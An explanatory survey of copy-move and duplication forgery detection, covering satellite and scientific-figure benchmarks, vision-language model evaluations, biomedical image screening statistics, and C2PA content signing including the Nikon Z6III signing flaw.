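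### Copied objects in satellite images

In *Challenging Dataset and Multi-Modal Gated Mixture of Experts Model for Remote Sensing*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about copy-move forgeries in satellite and aerial images. Earlier researchers had pasted objects at random, which put vehicles on rooftops and ships on land. This group copied vehicles, aircraft, ships, buildings, roads and vegetation to plausible places by hand, rotating and resizing them to fit. Their dataset, Real-RSCM, has 8,620 forgeries and 1,380 untouched images.

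Each forgery comes with at least 14 questions, and there are 50 possible answers in all. Basic questions concern the scene as a whole. Independent questions ask about a property of either the source or the target region. Related questions ask how the two regions compare, including whether the forger rotated the copy.

The researchers' own model, CM-MMoE, first learns to outline the source region, the target region and the background. It combines these outlines with the original image into one set of visual features, $v$. Six small networks, called experts, each process $v$, and a gate decides how much each one counts towards the answer. With $q$ for the features of the question,

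$$G = \text{softmax}\big(\text{top}_4(\text{Att}(v,q)\,W)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} G_i\,E_i(v)$$

Here $\text{Att}$ relates the image to the question, $W$ contains learned weights, and $E_i$ is the $i$th expert. The gate keeps the four highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. If the six scores were 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the first four experts would get weights of about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, and the last two would get none. The model can therefore use a different mixture of experts for a question about a ship's position than for one about the scenery.

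The table shows accuracy for four of the thirteen models. The first three questions are about the whole scene, and the other eleven are about the copying. MAC and BLIP-2 are general question-answering models, and STMA is an earlier satellite model by some of the same researchers.

| Model | First three questions | Other eleven | Rotation question alone | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (2018) | 95.2% | 78.8% | 55.1% | 84.8% |
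| BLIP-2 (2023) | 95.6% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 74.0% |
| STMA (2024) | 96.2% | 82.1% | 55.9% | 87.1% |
| CM-MMoE (2025) | 96.9% | 88.9% | 59.6% | 92.0% |

BLIP-2 was almost as good as CM-MMoE at questions about the scene but more than 20 points worse at questions about the copying, as one would expect from a model that recognises objects without comparing them closely. It also did worse than MAC, a smaller model.

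CM-MMoE had the advantage of training on exact outlines of the source and target regions. Its experts seem to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues simply concatenated the features instead of using the experts, overall accuracy was still 88.4%, and the best alternative design reached 90.9%.

No model reached 60% on the rotation question, which is a poor score if the answer is yes or no. The 2011 SIFT detector by Amerini and colleagues could estimate the rotation angle closely, though on different images. Conventional geometric methods may therefore suit this question better than a language model.

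The study also has no false alarm rate for the 1,380 untouched images. Since 86% of the collection is forged, a model that labeled every image as forged would usually be right.

### THEMIS and figures from scientific papers

*THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5, on fraud in scientific figures. These models are closer to the chatbots most people use than the general models in the satellite study were. The benchmark has 4,054 questions on seven kinds of figure, from charts to medical scans. It covers splicing, copy-move forgery, AI-generated content, reuse of material across panels, and text that contradicts the figure. The researchers made most of the forgeries from figures in 879 papers and took another 152 cases from 41 retracted papers, selected from 1,432.

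A program made the copy-move samples by outlining objects that covered 10% to 60% of a panel and pasting a copy of each far from its source, with a small random shift to make the positions look less regular. The researchers removed copies that crossed the panel's edge, covered blank margins, legends or text, or had visible seams. People checked a subset and discarded implausible samples, which left 92.

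Each model had to choose one of five answers: splicing, copy-move, AI-generated, no forgery or not sure. The instructions defined each option and described what to look for, so the models had more help than they would get from a user who just asked whether a picture was real.

To locate copied regions, the models named numbered blocks instead of marking pixels. One panel in the paper has two rows of three blocks. If the copy lay in blocks 2 and 3 and a model named 2, 3, 5 and 6, the IoU would be 2/4, or 50%. Naming all six blocks would still give 33%.

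The table shows results for ten of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier. A dash means the researchers reported no score on real cases.

| Model | Correct answer, artificial set | Block IoU, artificial set | Correct answer, real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 87.4% | 48.3% | 13.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.0% | 45.3% | – |
| o4-mini-high | 77.9% | 29.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.3% | 55.2% | 100.0% |
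| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 44.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 36.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.6% | 47.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.2% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 46.6% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.9% | 32.8% | 40.0% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. Of the 242 panels tested, 92 are forgeries and the other 150 are presumably unaltered. If so, a program that always answered "no forgery" would be right 62% of the time, and eight of the sixteen models scored lower. GPT-5's score amounts to 176 correct answers, which it could have reached by labelling all 150 unaltered panels correctly and detecting only 26 of the 92 forgeries.

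GPT-5 beat the constant answer "no forgery" by about 11 points on copy-move and apparently by about 10 on splicing. It scored only 43.5% on splicing, but only about 34% of the panels in that test appear to have been unaltered. The similar margins on the two tests complicate Ma and colleagues' conclusion that models detect copy-move forgeries more easily because these offer both suspicious edges and a matching region.

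A conventional detector should also find these copies easily, because the program moved each object without rotating or resizing it, and block detectors are good at finding exact copies. Ma and colleagues didn't run a block detector on their samples, however, and the repetitive texture of stained tissue might cause many false alarms.

Ordinary image processing greatly reduced the models' accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 72.7% to 48.9% after JPEG compression, 48.5% after resizing and 34.9% after blurring. Asking it to reason step by step added less than two points, though Llama 4 Maverick gained nine. A separate task gives some idea of how well the models handle transformed copies. They compared two panels and named the changes to the reused material, and GPT-5's F1 score fell from 38% to 17% as the number of changes rose from one to three.

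Qwen-VL-Max, the best model on artificial copy-move cases, dropped to 13.3% on real ones, so it is hard to accept Ma and colleagues' description of performance on the two sets as closely aligned. The real scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from only 15 cases. Even the perfect score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B is doubtful, because the model got none of the 11 real splices right, and a model that always answered "copy-move" would get the same two scores.

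These results are a weak guide to models from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may be much better at comparing regions.

### A separate encoder for editing traces

ForgerySleuth, from November 2024, combines a language model with a separate trace encoder. The encoder's first layers suppress the picture's content so that noise and other editing traces stand out. The language model writes its analysis and outputs a special marker that triggers a mask. The marker's vector represents the region the model flags as suspicious. A decoder compares this vector first with the traces and then with the picture's content, and draws the mask.

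On Coverage, the collection of copy-move forgeries, ForgerySleuth had a pixel F1 of 0.684 at a fixed threshold, compared with 0.600 for TruFor, the best earlier localiser in the comparison. Without the trace encoder, ForgerySleuth's F1 fell on two mixed collections, from 0.804 to 0.637 on CASIA v1 and from 0.518 to 0.323 on NIST16. Sun and colleagues did not repeat this test on Coverage, so it is unclear how much the encoder helps to find copied regions.

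The trace encoder sends its output only to the decoder, where it improves the mask. The language model writes its explanation from the picture and the question alone, even when it cites low-level evidence such as texture or sharpness. In *ForgeryGPT*, by contrast, a localiser first draws a mask, which the language model receives along with the question. The explanation can then draw on the mask, including any mistakes in it. Wang, Chen and colleagues objected in *ForgeryVCR* (February 2026) that existing models reason mainly in text, and gave their own model forensic tools.

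### Explanations and marked pixels

A model's fluent explanation may have little to do with the mask it produces. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 grade ForgerySleuth's explanations from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance and detail, but did not measure whether the text described the marked pixels. A final round of training on explanations revised by experts raised the grade from 8.71 to 9.45, while the masks' F1 scores on three collections changed by less than 0.01.

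The training text may contribute to this. To produce it, the researchers showed GPT-4o the altered region, named the type of edit and asked for the evidence. Experts corrected the drafts, but a model trained on such text may still learn to write convincing reasons for whatever verdict it reaches. *FOCA* (2026), which describes a detector that adds frequency traces, also evaluates explanations by text similarity and a language model's grades.

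In THEMIS, GPT-5 correctly answered "copy-move" for one micrograph but named the wrong blocks. For another, it named the right blocks but the wrong kind of forgery.

Some newer detectors learn to reason without any example explanations. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (Udayanga, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes one. During training, the model received one reward for using the required format and another for the right verdict. For an edited image, the verdict reward depended on how well the model's box overlapped the altered area. Two answers with the same verdict and box would receive the same reward even if one gave a false reason. A second network used the reasoning and the box to draw the mask, so a false reason could also affect which pixels were marked as edited.

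*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of explanations, though it studied edits that an AI editor had made from a one-sentence instruction, not copy-move forgeries. Three published language-model detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.58 on these edits, little or no better than guessing. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help annotate images but tested only older, openly available models.

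They also trained several versions of a small model. The version that wrote only a verdict and boxes around the edited regions had an AUC of 0.931, although much of this came from a trace that the editor leaves over the whole image. When the model wrote its reasoning first, the AUC fell to 0.531, close to random guessing (0.5). Putting the verdict before the reasoning and giving it more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.872.

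To test whether the verdict depended on the cited region, Nguyen and colleagues removed that region by inpainting and asked the model again. The version that reasoned first changed its verdict on 76.6% of edited images, compared with 36.9% when they removed a random region of the same shape. On authentic images that it had wrongly called edited, the figures were 67.6% and 36.6%. The explanations were therefore faithful in that the verdict depended on the cited region, but that region sometimes contained no edit.

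A similar test would suit copied regions. If a model labels one ship as a copy of another, painting over either ship should change its answer, but painting over an unrelated patch of sea should not.

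## Duplicated regions in biomedical research papers

A figure in a research paper is evidence for a claim, so a copied region can stand in for an experiment that nobody did. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) screened 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All of the papers mentioned Western blots, a method that separates the proteins in a sample and shows them as dark bands in parallel lanes. In 782 of them, or 3.8%, at least one figure contained an inappropriate duplication.

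Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked the papers by eye, and the researchers used no forensic software. She wrote in Microbiome Digest's *Our image duplication project on bioRxiv* (2016) that this took almost all her free time for two years. That works out at about 28 papers a day. A later study used the same criteria. Her co-author Arturo Casadevall explained in Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018) that a figure in that study counted as problematic only if all three researchers agreed.

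The 3.8% rate covers only biomedical papers with blots. The rate was below 2% until 2002, rose to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%. Bik and colleagues suggest that it rose because image-editing software created more opportunities for mistakes and fraud, and because authors had begun to prepare their own figures instead of working with professional photographers. Older figures also had lower resolution, so Bik may have missed some duplications in them.

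### Three categories, and the question of intent

The study sorted the 782 papers into three categories. A paper with several kinds of duplication went into the most serious one.

| Category | What appears twice | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | A whole panel, presented as two different experiments | 230 | 29.4% |
| Repositioning | Overlapping areas, one of them shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 45.5% |
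| Alteration | Part of a panel, such as a lane, a band or a group of cells | 196 | 25.1% |

The third category is the closest to copy-move forgery in photographs. But a published figure usually combines many panels in one image, so a panel that appears twice in a figure is also a copied region. Bik and colleagues also counted panels repeated in different figures of the same paper, which a search within one image can't find.

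Simple duplications are the most likely to be honest mistakes, since someone assembling a figure from forty similar files can easily insert the same one twice. Shifting, rotating or altering an image takes more deliberate effort, and the researchers thought these categories somewhat more likely to involve misconduct. Even then, two overlapping photographs may come from one specimen that somebody mislabelled. According to the study's abstract, at least half of the problematic papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation. The second and third categories together make up 71%, so the researchers evidently didn't treat every repositioned image as deliberate.

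For 559 of the affected papers, they also checked other work by the first and last authors. Of these 2,425 additional papers, 11.1% contained duplications, almost three times the original rate. Repetition makes a one-off mistake less plausible, but a careless laboratory would produce the same pattern as a dishonest one.

In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues examined 960 papers from the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and found duplications in 59. Editors followed up on these, which led to 41 corrections and 5 retractions, and the journal took no action in the other 13 cases. Bik, Fang and colleagues concluded that most of the duplications were errors in preparing figures. The "35,000 papers" in Retraction Watch's headline is an extrapolation to the whole literature, and it depends heavily on those five retractions. Five out of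 59 is compatible with a true retraction rate anywhere between about 3% and 19%, and that range doesn't account for the possibility that this journal is atypical.

### Why blots and microscope images are difficult

Almost every part of a blot matches the other parts to some extent. The bands are similar dark smudges on a grey background, and they are smooth, with few corners for a keypoint method to describe. A microscope image has more detail, but it may show hundreds of cells of the same type. The copied kitten and the row of windows caused the same two difficulties in ordinary photographs, but in biomedical images these difficulties are normal.

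Exact duplication can also be legitimate. Many blots include a loading control to show that each lane received the same amount of material. The control is a band for a protein, such as beta-actin, that should be about equally abundant in every sample. Figures from the same experiment may properly show the same control. Bik and colleagues therefore read a paper's methods and results before counting a repeated panel as a problem. A detector that analyzes only pixels can't make this check. It may also match an enlarged inset with the picture it came from, or match two scale bars.

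For *Benchmarking Scientific Image Forgery Detectors*, researchers made forgeries from scientific images with no known problems and tested existing copy-move detectors on them. Every detector they tested did poorly, and they concluded that scientific images might need specialised ones.

### BioFors

*BioFors* (2021) provided a benchmark with real cases. Its 47,805 images come from 1,031 papers in Bik's survey, and 335 of those papers contained at least one manipulated figure. The images are microscopy images, blots and gels, photographs taken without a microscope, and scatter plots produced by a cell-sorting machine. The benchmark's three tasks are to detect duplication between two images, duplication within an image (the copy-move task), and abrupt edges where someone has joined pieces together.

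Results on BioFors usually take the form of a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TN$ is the number of unaltered pixels or images that the detector left unmarked. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Unlike F1, MCC takes these correct negatives into account.

Older detectors scored low. On duplication within an image, BusterNet had an MCC of 0.269 for whole images and 0.107 for pixels, although it was designed to find copied regions. The dense matching method that Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva published in 2015 uses no training images and did much better, at 0.564 and 0.353. On microscopy, it was good at identifying images that contained a duplication (0.764) but very poor at outlining the duplicated regions (0.197).

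### BioTamperNet

These scores appear in *BioTamperNet* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026), which presents a newer detector. Both researchers also helped create BioFors. Their network processes images in pairs, so it can search for duplication between two images or within one. To search a single image, it cuts the image into two parts and treats them as a pair.

The network represents each picture as a grid of 40 × 40 locations and calculates the similarity between every two of them. Each location is of course most similar to itself and to its neighbours, so the network multiplies each similarity by

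$$K = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two locations and $\sigma$ sets how far the suppression reaches. If $\sigma$ were 3, a location's similarity to itself would become 0, a match one step away would keep 10% of its strength, and a match nine steps away would keep 90%.

A second step handles repetition by giving less weight to matches between cells that resemble many others. The network converts the similarities into shares in both directions and multiplies the two shares. If a copied cell and its source each account for 80% of the other's total, the product is 0.64. If a cell in a cluster looks equally like nine others, each of them accounts for about 11% of its total, and if the shares are the same in the other direction, the product is only about 0.01.

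BioFors has no forged training images, so Nandi and Natarajan made their own by inserting duplicated patches into authentic images, sometimes using a generative network. The table compares the resulting detector with earlier ones at detecting duplication within an image. It also includes Integscan, a second detector by the same researchers. "All types" adds photographs taken without a microscope.

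| Detector | Microscopy, images | Microscopy, pixels | Blots, images | Blots, pixels | All types, images | All types, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matching (2015) | 0.764 | 0.197 | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.564 | 0.353 |
| BusterNet (2018) | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.226 | 0.076 | 0.269 | 0.107 |
| TruFor (2023) | 0.336 | 0.199 | 0.351 | 0.106 | 0.337 | 0.201 |
| BioTamperNet (2026) | 0.827 | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.701 | 0.534 |
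| Integscan (2026) | 0.906 | 0.604 | 0.768 | 0.694 | 0.793 | 0.614 |

BioTamperNet's largest improvement was in outlining the copies in microscope images. It was only slightly better than the 2015 method at deciding which of these images contain a copy. It still raised false alarms on highly repetitive textures and clusters of cells, and it had trouble with densely stained blots and with copies that overlap their source.

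During training, the researchers used the true mask to decide where to cut a single image in two. If they cut the test images the same way, the results are too optimistic, because someone checking an unknown figure has no such mask. The paper also reports a pixel MCC of 0.965 on one collection of synthetic forgeries and 0.913 on another, then gives their average as 0.628, which is impossible.

### Rescind

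*Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) introduces both Integscan and a much larger collection of forgeries to train on, with 581,865 images. About 48,000 are the BioFors images, and the researchers made the rest in three equal sets. In the first, a program outlined a structure such as a cell cluster and copied, moved, rotated or erased it. In the second, generative networks filled the chosen areas. In the third, a generator followed a written instruction, for example to duplicate a protein band in a new position so that the results look consistent.

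Making the third set takes several steps. One model identifies the type of image, another outlines a region, and a program makes a rough forgery there. The generator Stable Diffusion then redraws the region according to the instruction. Finally, a medical language model describes the result, and the researchers discard the image if the description doesn't fit the instruction. This set scored best on standard measures of image quality, but that is modest evidence of realism because the scores came from software rather than from biologists who read blots professionally.

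Integscan combines each image with a written prompt, chosen to suit the image type, before it draws a mask. The prompts seem to help only a little. When the researchers trained it on forgeries made without prompts, its F1 score on the third set fell from 78.9% to 75.0%. Leaving a whole type of image out of the training data mattered more. Integscan had an F1 of 63.4% on cell-sorting plots when trained without them, and 70.4% on microscope images when trained without those.

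Integscan has an F1 of 97.4% in one of the paper's tests on real duplications between two images. Another table lists its pixel MCC as 0.604 on what appears to be the same test. Both could be right only if the duplicated areas covered more than 90% of the pixels, which is hard to believe. The MCC is the safer figure because the paper also reports scores for other detectors on the same images.

### The Recod.ai/LUC competition

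BioFors and Rescind mostly measure how well their own creators' detectors perform. A competition in 2025 and 2026 let anyone attempt the problem. João Phillipe Cardenuto, Anderson Rocha and Daniel Moreira organised it with Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and the engineering association IEEE, according to Moreira's web page. Recod.ai is a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil, and LUC is Loyola University Chicago, where Moreira teaches.

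SCIFOR Workshop's *Scientific Image Forensics Workshop* justifies the event by reporting that retractions over forged images had quadrupled in two decades, mainly because of duplication and manipulation. It adds that general forensic tools often failed on biomedical figures, so journals still relied largely on people to check them.

71North's *Kaggle*, a university studio's notice about the contest, describes the data as confirmed forgeries from more than 2,000 retracted papers. *Spectral Forensics of Diffusion Attention Graphs for Copy-Move Forgery Detection* counts 5,128 labelled images in the data, of which 2,751 were forged and 2,377 authentic. A forged image can contain several separate duplications. The description of a derived collection, Emulated Inc's *Scientific Image Copy-Move Forgery* (2026), explains that each duplication has its own mask in the training data.

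Programs had to label each test image "authentic" or supply masks of its duplicated regions. According to TheJoAI's *Recod.ai/LUC*, entrants could use outside data and ready-made models, but their programs had to run on Kaggle's machines within a time limit and without internet access. Entries were scored with a metric designed for the contest, so the scores are not interchangeable with the F1 or MCC of the detectors above.

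Albumentations' *Recod.ai/LUC* lists 1,405 competitors in 1,192 teams and a $55,000 prize. Most of them found the task very hard. CLIST's *Recod.ai/LUC* shows some of the provisional standings in early December 2025, 38 days before the competition ended. The entrant in 160th place scored 0.31, and those in 230th, 436th and 502nd all scored 0.30. With scores this close across hundreds of places, many entries may have given the same simple answer, such as calling nearly every image authentic.

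### The winning method

Uladzislau Leketush won and later released a simplified version of his program. The *Forgeryscope* page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, explains how it works but gives no score. The program first divides the figure into panels and works out what each panel is, whereas most copy-move detectors search the whole figure for matching pixels.

Suppose a figure has four blots, six microscope images and two graphs. The program drops the graphs, since graphs legitimately look alike. It then uses a network trained for each image type to turn the remaining panels into lists of numbers, and compares only panels of the same type. This leaves 6 + 15 = 21 pairs, instead of 66 for all twelve panels.

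Pairs that look similar enough go on to keypoint matching. For microscope images, the program collects up to 4,096 SIFT keypoints from each panel, and a neural network called LightGlue matches them. The program accepts a pair only if at least eight matches fit the same geometry and the average match is strong. SIFT finds too few keypoints in blots, so the program uses learned keypoints that Leketush had adapted to them. If no two blots match as a whole, it compares their individual lanes. It then merges the results, so three copies of one panel become a single group.

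Much of this is familiar from older detectors, including SIFT. The new part is the knowledge of how biologists build figures, which removes many false matches before the search begins. Qasmi (2026) objects that such a system needs several separately trained models and a lot of hand-labelled data, in *Exploiting Frozen Self-Supervised Features for Copy-Move Forgery Localisation in Biomedical Research Images*. The released version compares microscope panels with each other but doesn't look for repetition inside one, so it would apparently miss a cell cloned within a single photograph. It is a version of the winning entry, which suggests that reused panels made up a large part of the test.

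### An F1 of 0.563 and a score of 0.31

Qasmi's own entry came 65th. It uses DINOv2, a general image model from Meta, followed by a small network that draws a mask. The May 2026 preprint reports an F1 of 0.563 on 1,027 images that Qasmi held out from the training data. This score isn't comparable to the 0.31 that earned 160th place in December, because the two numbers measure different things.

Qasmi chose the thresholds that turn the network's output into a mask by trying many combinations on those same 1,027 held-out images and keeping the best. The score is therefore somewhat optimistic, although Qasmi reports that nearby settings did about as well. The held-out images also came from the same pool as the training images, which Qasmi split at random within each class. If two figures from one retracted paper fell on different sides of the split, the network was tested on an image very similar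 to one it had trained on. The contest, by contrast, used hidden images whose labels Qasmi never had.

How authentic images are scored may matter most. If the 1,027 images had the same share of authentic images as the full set, about 476 were authentic. F1 is undefined for an authentic image with an empty mask, so researchers have to choose a value, and many choose 1. If Qasmi did so and averaged over images, a program that answered "authentic" every time would score 0.46.

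The preprint's separate scores for ten forged images support this reading. Six scored 0, the best scored 0.803, and the mean was 0.257. If all forged images averaged 0.257 and the program correctly cleared 92% of the authentic ones, the overall score would be 0.563. Ten images are too few to confirm it, but their scores are a better measure of the detector's ability to find copies than the reported overall score.

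Despite the preprint's title, the DINOv2 features didn't stay frozen, because Qasmi adjusted all twelve blocks of this version of the model in the second stage of training. The program also shrinks every figure to 518 × 518 pixels and describes it with a 37 × 37 grid. In a figure 4,000 pixels wide, each grid cell is about 108 original pixels across, so a small band can fit entirely inside one cell. The network also doesn't explicitly compare one region with another, but Qasmi proposes adding this comparison.

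### How journals screen figures

The *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening the images in all accepted manuscripts in 2002, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *image manipulation cleaning up the scholarly record* (2016). In Bik's survey of 40 journals, it had the lowest rate of papers with duplications, at 0.3%, compared with 4.3% for *PLoS One* and 12.4% for the *International Journal of Oncology*. Bik and colleagues took this as a sign that screening works. It probably does, but a journal known for checking may also attract more careful authors, and the researchers worried that authors with bad figures would submit them elsewhere.

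Few journals can find someone with Bik's skill and patience for spotting duplicated images. Companies such as Proofig and Imagetwin sell software that searches a manuscript for repeated panels and compares its figures with published ones. The comparison with published figures is important because Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2025), in *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, found that duplication between articles was common in retracted work. A copy-move detector that examines one figure at a time can't find this duplication.

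A vendor benefits if editors believe the problem is large and its product solves it. The vendor also chooses which images to test and which results to publish. An accuracy figure from a sales page is weak evidence unless it comes with a false alarm rate on ordinary manuscripts. Academic researchers have a milder version of the same interest. For example, Cardenuto and colleagues, who build specialised tools, concluded that such tools could help.

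The false alarm rate matters so much because most papers have no problematic duplication. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 papers, 3.8% of them contain a problematic duplication, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 342 of the 380 affected papers and 481 of the 9,620 unaffected ones, so more than half of the flagged papers would be false alarms. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest rates in Bik's survey.

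| Papers affected | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 27 | 499 | 5% |
| 3.8% | 342 | 481 | 42% |
| 12.4% | 1,116 | 438 | 72% |

Software that caught every affected paper would raise the figure in the middle row only to 44%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 78%. Even the 5% rate is demanding because it applies to whole papers. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% in a paper with seven figures, the software can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.7% per figure. In one test, MSN, the network by Jiang and colleagues, wrongly flagged 45% of the authentic photographs, which are easier material than biomedical figures.

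Even when a flag is correct, an editor has to read the methods, ask the authors for their original files and give them a chance to explain, because the duplication may be accidental. If the software found all three of Bik's categories equally well, about 100 of the 342 papers would contain simple duplications, the kind most likely to be an honest mistake. Just looking at the figures for all 823 flags would take about 410 hours, at half an hour each. That is still far less time than reading 10,000 papers would take, so imperfect software can be useful as a first filter, though it would be a poor basis for automatic rejection.

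### Generated figures

An author can now fabricate a result without copying anything, by using an image generator to draw a new blot or field of cells. A search for duplicates will find none. Bik's survey only covered papers up to 2014, before generators could do this convincingly, so its 3.8% can't be used to estimate how many generated figures have now been published.

This makes duplication checks less useful against deliberate fraud. In the example of 10,000 papers, suppose that every paper in the alteration category, about 95 of the 380, had used generated images instead of partly copied ones. The software would then miss these papers, which are among the most suspicious. It would catch about 256 papers instead of 342, with about as many false alarms as before, so the share of correct flags would fall from 42% to 35%.

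Screening for duplicated regions would still find most of what it found before image generators. People can still insert the wrong file, which was the main cause of duplication at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, and a duplicated panel in a paper from 2009 is as easy to find as ever. When copying was the easiest way to fake a blot, finding no copies was at least mild evidence that the blot was real. That evidence is getting weaker each year because generators can produce a fake blot without copying.

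In Rescind's third set, a generator redraws a copied band or cell, and the result resembles the source without repeating its fine detail. MSN's score fell by almost half on objects redrawn this way. Nandi and Natarajan plan to give their forgery tools only to verified researchers, but Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, is freely available.

Detectors of generated material work best on output from the generators they were trained on, and other detectors have a similar limitation. BioTamperNet had a pixel MCC of 0.913 on blots with synthetic manipulations, while TruFor, trained on photographs, had only 0.457 on the same images.

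Some journals also require the original, uncropped scans of every blot, which often quickly reveal an innocent mix-up. A generator can fake a scan too, but a forger would then have to invent consistent files for every repeat of the experiment, with plausible dates and instrument settings, in case an editor asks for them.

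## Signatures and watermarks added before an image is altered

A camera or owner can protect a photograph before anyone alters it by adding either a signature computed from the pixels or a faint watermark within them. Anyone who receives the file can then check whether the signature or watermark still matches, which reveals any later change. The detectors described so far instead look for traces in the finished file, which a forger may have removed. Checking a signature or watermark doesn't depend on recognising copies, so rows of identical windows can't cause false alarms, but it works only on images that were protected before they were altered.

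### Signing a photograph

The main standard for signed photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera that supports the standard computes a hash when it takes a picture, which is a short string of digits that depends on the whole picture. The camera writes a manifest containing the hash, details of the camera and usually a thumbnail, then signs the manifest with a private key and embeds it in the file. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature was made by the holder of the private key. The hash excludes the part of the file that holds the manifest, because the manifest has to contain the hash and can't be finished before the hash is computed.

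If the photographer then crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest, with a hash of the new version, a list of edits and its own signature. The program keeps the first manifest as part of the history. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, lets later editors remove some statements, for example to protect a photographer's identity, but not the hash or the list of edits.

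To verify the file, a program checks the latest signature, recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.0*, which documents software for these checks, distinguishes "valid" files from "trusted" ones. In a valid file, the hashes and signature are consistent. A trusted file is also signed with a certificate that traces back to a recognised authority. A forger could make a valid file with a home-made certificate, but it would not be trusted.

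### How one copied region changes the hash

Suppose a picture is a single row of eight pixels with the values 120, 121, 119, 30, 32, 120, 122 and 121. The two dark pixels are a bird in a pale sky. A toy hash multiplies each value by its position, adds the products and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The total is 3,541, so the hash is 49.

A forger now hides the bird by copying the first two pixels over it. The total rises to 4,346 and the hash becomes 78. The signed manifest still contains 49, so the check fails.

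A forger can easily bring the toy hash back to 49 by lowering the seventh pixel by 3 and the eighth by 1, a change nobody would see. Real manifests use hashes such as SHA-256, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and C2PA considers a match practically impossible, even for someone trying to produce one. The forger also can't replace the signed hash without the private key.

A hash mismatch doesn't show where a copied region is, or even that there is one, because saving the picture at a slightly lower JPEG quality also changes the hash. The thumbnail may be more useful. The manifest has a separate hash for each of its statements, so if the forger left the manifest in the file, the thumbnail would still match its own hash, and an analyst could see a small version of the bird.

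### Missing signatures and new ones

A careful forger would delete the manifest, leaving an ordinary unsigned photograph. A missing signature may therefore mean forgery, but it may also mean that the photograph came from an older camera or that software dropped the manifest. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials.

A missing signature is more suspicious when the recipient expects one. If Reuters had given its freelancers signing cameras in 2006 and required signed files, Adnan Hajj would have had to explain why his smoke photograph had no valid signature. The rule would not have helped with the Iranian missile photograph, because the Revolutionary Guards' media arm could have released it unsigned. Reuters has since worked with Canon on a newsroom system that Canon designed to preserve the camera's record through editing and publication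 (Canon, 2026).

C2PA also allows for a backup copy of the manifest in an online store, which can be found using a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its appearance. This could recover the original thumbnail even if a forger deleted the embedded manifest. But the watermark or fingerprint has to tolerate some editing, so finding the manifest this way doesn't prove that the pixels are unchanged.

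Adding a new signature can also obscure an earlier hash mismatch. If a forger clones a region in ordinary software and then opens the file in a program that supports C2PA, the program should record that the old hash no longer matches. It can still sign the new version with a hash that does match. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests*, later checks report only errors not already recorded in the file's history, so someone who looks only at the final result might miss the mismatch.

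### A valid signature on a picture the camera didn't take

Nikon released signing software for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken.

The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines a new shot with a raw file already on the memory card. Horshack explained in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) that the camera accepted any valid Z6III raw file, including one from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, and then signed the result as its own. His first demonstration used a photo, taken with the second camera, of a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!". He later generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign it.

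Both signatures passed validation without Horshack breaking the cryptography. The hash matched the file, but the file didn't show what the camera's sensor had recorded. A forger could presumably clone smoke in a raw file and have the camera sign it the same way, though Horshack didn't try a copy-move forgery. Even a camera without this flaw may sign a photograph of a high-quality print. An analyst should therefore still search a signed picture for duplicated regions, which the signature doesn't hide.

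Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and said it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. This also invalidated the credentials on early users' genuine photographs. Revoking the certificates didn't immediately stop the forgeries, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Cameras with certificates could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, and the available validation tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures correctly failed it. On 25 August 2026, almost a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

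### Fragile, semi-fragile and robust watermarks

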